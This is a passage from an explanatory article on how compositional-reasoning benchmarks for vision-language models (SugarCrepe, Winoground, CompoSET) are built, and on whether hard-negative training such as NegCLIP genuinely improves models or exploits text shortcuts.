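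*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends replacing fixed filters like Vera with a model that learns the shortcuts. A blind model is trained on the text of part of a benchmark and tested on the rest. On VSI-Bench, which tests visual and spatial reasoning, this training raised a blind model's score by 17.9 points. Removing the most predictable questions then lowered another model's blind score from 44.7% to 32.0%. The method can find shortcuts nobody thought to look for, but only those the chosen model can learn.

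## Measuring again: were the improvements real?

Hard-negative training tries to repair CLIP by adding altered, wrong captions to its training batches, which otherwise rarely contain any. The best-known version is NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced together with ARO. For image i, the quantity to minimise becomes

−log [ exp(c · s(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)) / ( Σⱼ exp(c · s(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) + Σⱼ exp(c · s(Iᵢ, Tⱼ⁻)) ) ]

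where Tⱼ⁻ is the altered version of caption j. The loss is now small only if the true caption outscores the altered ones too.

NegCLIP and similar models did much better than CLIP on the older benchmarks. Hsieh and colleagues trained and tested such models again to see how much of the improvement would remain on SugarCrepe.

### The same models on two tests

For a fair comparison, they rebuilt the older tests on COCO images, which SugarCrepe also uses. CREPE's program wrote the replacements, swaps and negations. Every item had two captions, so chance was 50% on both tests. The team then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, either in the ordinary way or with one kind of hard negative from the same program. These are the 2023 scores, in per cent:

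| Training | Old-style Replace | Old-style Swap | SugarCrepe Replace | SugarCrepe Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.7 | 71.6 | 80.8 | 63.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.1 | 68.8 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| With Replace negatives | 94.5 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 74.9 |
| With Swap negatives | 82.9 | 94.5 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| With negations | 77.2 | 68.9 | 85.0 | 70.3 |
| People | 95.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 99.5 |

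Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training on Replace negatives raised the Replace score on the old-style test from 77.1% to 94.5%, almost the human level. On SugarCrepe, the score rose only from 84.8% to 88.3%. The training removed about three quarters of the errors on the old-style test but less than a quarter on SugarCrepe, so the smaller gain isn't just due to SugarCrepe leaving less room for improvement.

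Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned text shortcuts. A CLIP-type model always receives an image, but its text encoder can still learn to give odd sentences vectors that score low with almost any image.

Another possible explanation is the similarity between the training negatives and the old-style test. The same program generated both, so the models had trained on exactly the kind of question they then faced. A model might have learned something real about replaced words and still struggle with ChatGPT's negatives only because they differ from the ones it trained on.

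The scores on swaps count against the idea that unfamiliar changes were the main obstacle. The model trained on replacements had not been trained on swaps, yet it gained 21 points on the old-style ones and only 4 on SugarCrepe's. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the old-style swaps should have been hard too. Many of the program's replacements and swaps sound odd, so a model that had learned to reject odd sentences would do well on both. Training on negations gave an even clearer result, raising the old-style negation score from 61.2% to 99.5%. The other scores barely changed, as one would expect if the model had learned to detect "no" and "not".

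Unfamiliarity probably still plays some part. When Hsieh and colleagues trained a different CLIP-type model from scratch, including Replace negatives in the training raised its score by 19 points on old-style replacements but by fewer than 7 on old-style swaps. Training on negatives written by ChatGPT and testing on both sets would help separate the two explanations.

Even the smaller gains on SugarCrepe may overstate the improvement in compositional reasoning, because the benchmark also has text shortcuts. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's correct captions, raised the Swap score by 7.6 points without any hard negatives. Some of that gain may come from learning what COCO captions usually look like.

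### CLIP models without the extra training

Hsieh and colleagues also tested 17 CLIP models with no further training. The table gives the best score that any of them reached in each category, in per cent:

| Category | Best CLIP model, 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 96.9 | 100 |
| Replace attribute | 88.1 | 99 |
| Replace relation | 74.8 | 97 |
| Swap object | 67.5 | 99 |
| Swap attribute | 74.9 | 100 |
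| Add object | 93.1 | 99 |
| Add attribute | 86.1 | 99 |

The best models scored close to people on replaced objects but far below them on swaps. Udandarao and colleagues later trained a blind captioner, which scores captions without seeing the images, and it beat the best of the 17 models on both kinds of swap. Even a score of 74.9% is therefore weak evidence that a model was matching attributes to the right objects.

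Four of the models came from one project, DataComp, and their training sets ranged from 13 million to 13 billion image-text pairs. From the smallest set to the largest, the score on replaced objects rose from 56.9% to 95.5%, while the score on swapped objects rose from 50.8% to only 65.0%. Model size also varied, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. The swapped-object category has only 246 items, which gives each score a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between models in that category mean little.

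### Adding a second true caption

A model can learn to reject altered captions without learning which alterations make a caption false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues tested for this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) using hard positives, which are captions altered as slightly as hard negatives but still true. Krishna is the senior author of this paper too.

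Each item has an image and three captions. For Replace, the team took caption pairs from VL-CheckList and wrote synonyms by hand:

- original: "cutting board next to pan"
- hard positive: "cutting board near pan"
- hard negative: "cutting board far from pan"

For Swap, they started from ARO. "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat", which is still true, or "the open cat and the crouched door", which is false. A model succeeds only if it scores both the original and the reordered caption above the false one.

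On Replace items, CLIP's score fell from 61.6% on the original two-caption test to 46.8% with the hard positive included. That drop proves little by itself, because adding a third caption also lowered chance from 50% to 33.3%. A random ordering of three captions puts the false one last only a third of the time. CLIP was 11.6 points above chance before the change and 13.5 points above it afterwards.

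DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives and on several captions per image written by a language model. Its score fell from 87.6% to 48.9%, and its lead over CLIP shrank from 26 points to 2.

The published figures also allow a calculation that is not in the paper. Kamath and colleagues report "brittleness", the share of items on which the false caption lands between the two true ones. Combined with the other two scores, it gives the share of items on which the hard positive beat the false caption:

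| Model, Replace items | Original beats false | Both true captions beat false | Hard positive beats false (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 55.2 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 57.1 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuned on hard negatives | 73.9 | 55.7 | 58.5 |
| Fine-tuned on hard negatives and positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 63.9 |

DAC-LLM was right 87.6% of the time when the true caption had its original wording, but only about half the time, no better than guessing, when a synonym replaced one word.

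Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every altered caption is false. A model can therefore lower its loss by giving a low score to anything that looks altered, whether or not the meaning has changed. The average matching scores fit this account. CLIP's were 0.234 for the original caption, 0.229 for the hard positive and 0.226 for the hard negative. DAC-LLM's were 0.160, 0.131 and 0.134, so it scored true paraphrases slightly below false captions. Some of the handwritten synonyms are also unusual in captions ("white horse within field"), which may have made the paraphrases look altered.

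The evidence on swaps is less damaging. By the same calculation, NegCLIP ranked the reordered true caption above the false one about 69% of the time, compared with 60% for CLIP, so most of its improvement carried over to the new wording. However, hard positives don't remove every text shortcut. A caption like "the open cat and the crouched door" can be rejected without seeing the picture, so a model that had learned to reject implausible captions would pass these items.

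Kamath and colleagues then trained a model on both kinds of altered caption. For each of 591,753 COCO captions, they used a language model to write one hard positive and CREPE's program to write one hard negative. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, training on both raised the three-caption score from 55.7% to 58.0% on Replace and from 60.5% to 61.1% on Swap. People scored 97% on Replace and 100% on Swap. Training on only one kind of change did not help much with the other, so the models had not learned a general rule about which changes preserve meaning. A model trained on hard positives alone tended to make the opposite mistake of treating alterations as if they preserved meaning.

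Later results on SugarCrepe++, which also requires two true captions to outscore a false one, support the same conclusion. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports substantial drops there for methods trained on hard negatives. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) reports that CLoVe, another hard-negative method, beat CLIP on SugarCrepe by 84.9% to 78.6% but lost to it on SugarCrepe++ by 56.1% to 65.5%. NegCLIP kept a lead of about 2 points over CLIP on SugarCrepe++, so the damage varies with the method.

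### Recognising the parts and combining them

A higher score on full captions could mean that a model has become better at combining parts, or just at recognising them. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to separate the two. Mona Gandhi also co-authored CREPE.

They built captions from Visual Genome scene graphs and tested each part twice with the same replacement. If the full caption mentions a dark brown sofa in a living room, one item changes "sofa" to "chair" in the full caption. The matching item compares "There is a sofa in the image" with "There is a chair in the image". The score on the short captions is called *recognition*. The *integration gap* is the share of that score lost in the full captions:

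gap = 1 − (full-caption score / recognition)

To reduce text shortcuts, the team discarded items until three text-only models scored close to chance. These were Vera and a grammar model, as in SugarCrepe, plus GPT-2. Before this step, GPT-2 chose the true caption up to 75% of the time on some kinds of item. The balancing removed more than half the items. As with SugarCrepe, another text-only model might still exploit a shortcut that these three missed.

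The results are in per cent and include CE-CLIP and CLIC. CE-CLIP uses hard negatives, while CLIC, from *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025), uses both hard negatives and hard positives. The full-caption scores are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | SugarCrepe | Recognition | Integration gap | Full captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.0 | 69.5 | 2.3 | 67.9 |
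| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 72.8 | 3.0 | 70.6 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 72.6 | 3.7 | 69.9 |
| CLIC | 84.0 | 70.8 | −0.8 | 71.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 91.3 | 86.1 | 1.8 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7 | 89.8 | 0.2 | 89.6 |

NegCLIP's gain on full captions is under 3 points, but it suggests that hard-negative training improves something beyond the use of obvious text shortcuts. The improvement was in recognition, and the integration gap grew. CE-CLIP gained the most on SugarCrepe of the CLIP variants tested, but CLIC did better on full captions here.

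The gaps are small for every model in the table, but this doesn't mean the models have little trouble combining parts. Every false caption replaces a part and none swaps two, so recognising the parts is often enough. The short captions also require some combination, since testing a relation involves two objects and the link between them.

Gandhi and colleagues found that accuracy on attributes still fell as captions included more attributes, while adding objects or relations had much less effect. This held even for the generative models, which produce text and process the image and words together.

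### What newer models can do

Gandhi and colleagues tested four fairly small, openly available generative models on SugarCrepe. The models scored between 91.3% and 94.7%, far above the CLIP models of 2023. The team asked each model whether the image showed what the caption described and used the probability of "yes" as the matching score.

Scores on Winoground have risen too. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) report a group score of 69.8% for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. CLIP scored 8.0% in 2022, and people scored 85.5%. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so its score probably understates what the best current models can do. CLIP-type models have improved much less. Among those with Winoground results listed by Delisle and Perona in October 2026, the best scored 15.2%, still below the chance level of 16.7%.

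A model that scores high on a test with images may still be basing some answers on the text. *MIRAGE* (2026) compared the accuracy of frontier models with and without the images. In every combination of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. For example, a model that scored 80% with images and 45% without them (invented numbers) would have gained only 35 points from the images. But some of the accuracy without images comes from lucky guesses rather than text shortcuts.

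*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct example. A model has to complete the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The text alone suggests "volleyball", but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. The team looked at cases where open generative models got such a sentence wrong from the text alone and gave the same wrong answer after receiving the image. In these cases, Gemma 3 4B recognised the correct activity 92.9% of the time when asked about it directly, but rejected the misleading alternatives only 16.1% of the time. A tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of this, since the correct answer was "yes" to the first kind of question and "no" to the second. The study shows that text can override what a model has recognised, but the selected cases don't show how often this happens.

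Some newer tests are much harder to answer from the text alone. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, a model given only the text passed just 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts.

### Do paired tests understate ability?

Zhu and colleagues argue that Winoground's group score, which requires every correct pairing to beat every incorrect one, makes models look worse than they are. They propose adding up the scores for each way of matching the two images with the two captions, and checking whether the correct matching has the higher total:

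s(I₁, T₁) + s(I₂, T₂) > s(I₁, T₂) + s(I₂, T₁)

The earlier invented example of the girl and the man failed the group score because the second image scored high with both captions. It passes here because the correct pairings total 0.31 + 0.34 = 0.65, while the swapped pairings total 0.29 + 0.33 = 0.62. A general bias toward one image adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels out.

With this measure, one CLIP model's Winoground score rose from 7.3% to 60.0%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 69.8% to 91.4%. The score expected from random guessing also rises, from 16.7% to 50%, so CLIP's 60% is only 10 points above chance. That is similar to what CLIP models scored on SugarCrepe's swaps. Results on the two benchmarks are more consistent than their usual scores suggest.

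Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as the first to surpass human performance on Winoground, but the human figure of 85.5% comes from the stricter group score. People might well score higher under the new rule too. The new rule also uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image, information that a search engine choosing among separate pictures would not have. The rule makes no difference on SugarCrepe, where each item has only one image, so it cannot explain the weak results there.

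*Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) shows how much of the failure remains after a similar correction, which removes the influence of content that the paired candidates share. For one CLIP model, the correction raised the group score from 9.0% to 31.0%, while the text score stayed at 31.0%. In the other 69% of examples, at least one image scored higher with the wrong caption, which the correction could not fix. The corrected group score equals the text score, for which chance is 25%, so 31% is still poor.

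Delisle and Perona make the opposite criticism of Winoground, that its images may be too easy to tell apart, because the two pictures in a pair often show entirely different scenes. In their own benchmark, CompoSET, a program edits one detail of a generated image. This changes about 8% of the pixels on average, whereas paired images in Winoground differ in about 97%. All 22 CLIP-type models had group scores below the chance level of 16.7%, and the best reached 13.9%. NegCLIP scored 7.0%, compared with 4.4% for the CLIP model of the same size. On a sample of 200 items, the generative model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5%, but two other generative models scored 12.0% and 13.0%.

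CompoSET uses the strict group score, so Zhu and colleagues' objection applies to these low numbers too. It applies less to the comparison between two kinds of colour change, since both use the same score. The 22 CLIP-type models scored between 17.2% and 52.4% when the edit gave one object a new colour. When the edit swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of them scored 5.8% or less. The exception was DreamLIP, which was trained with detailed new captions for each image and scored 18.6%.
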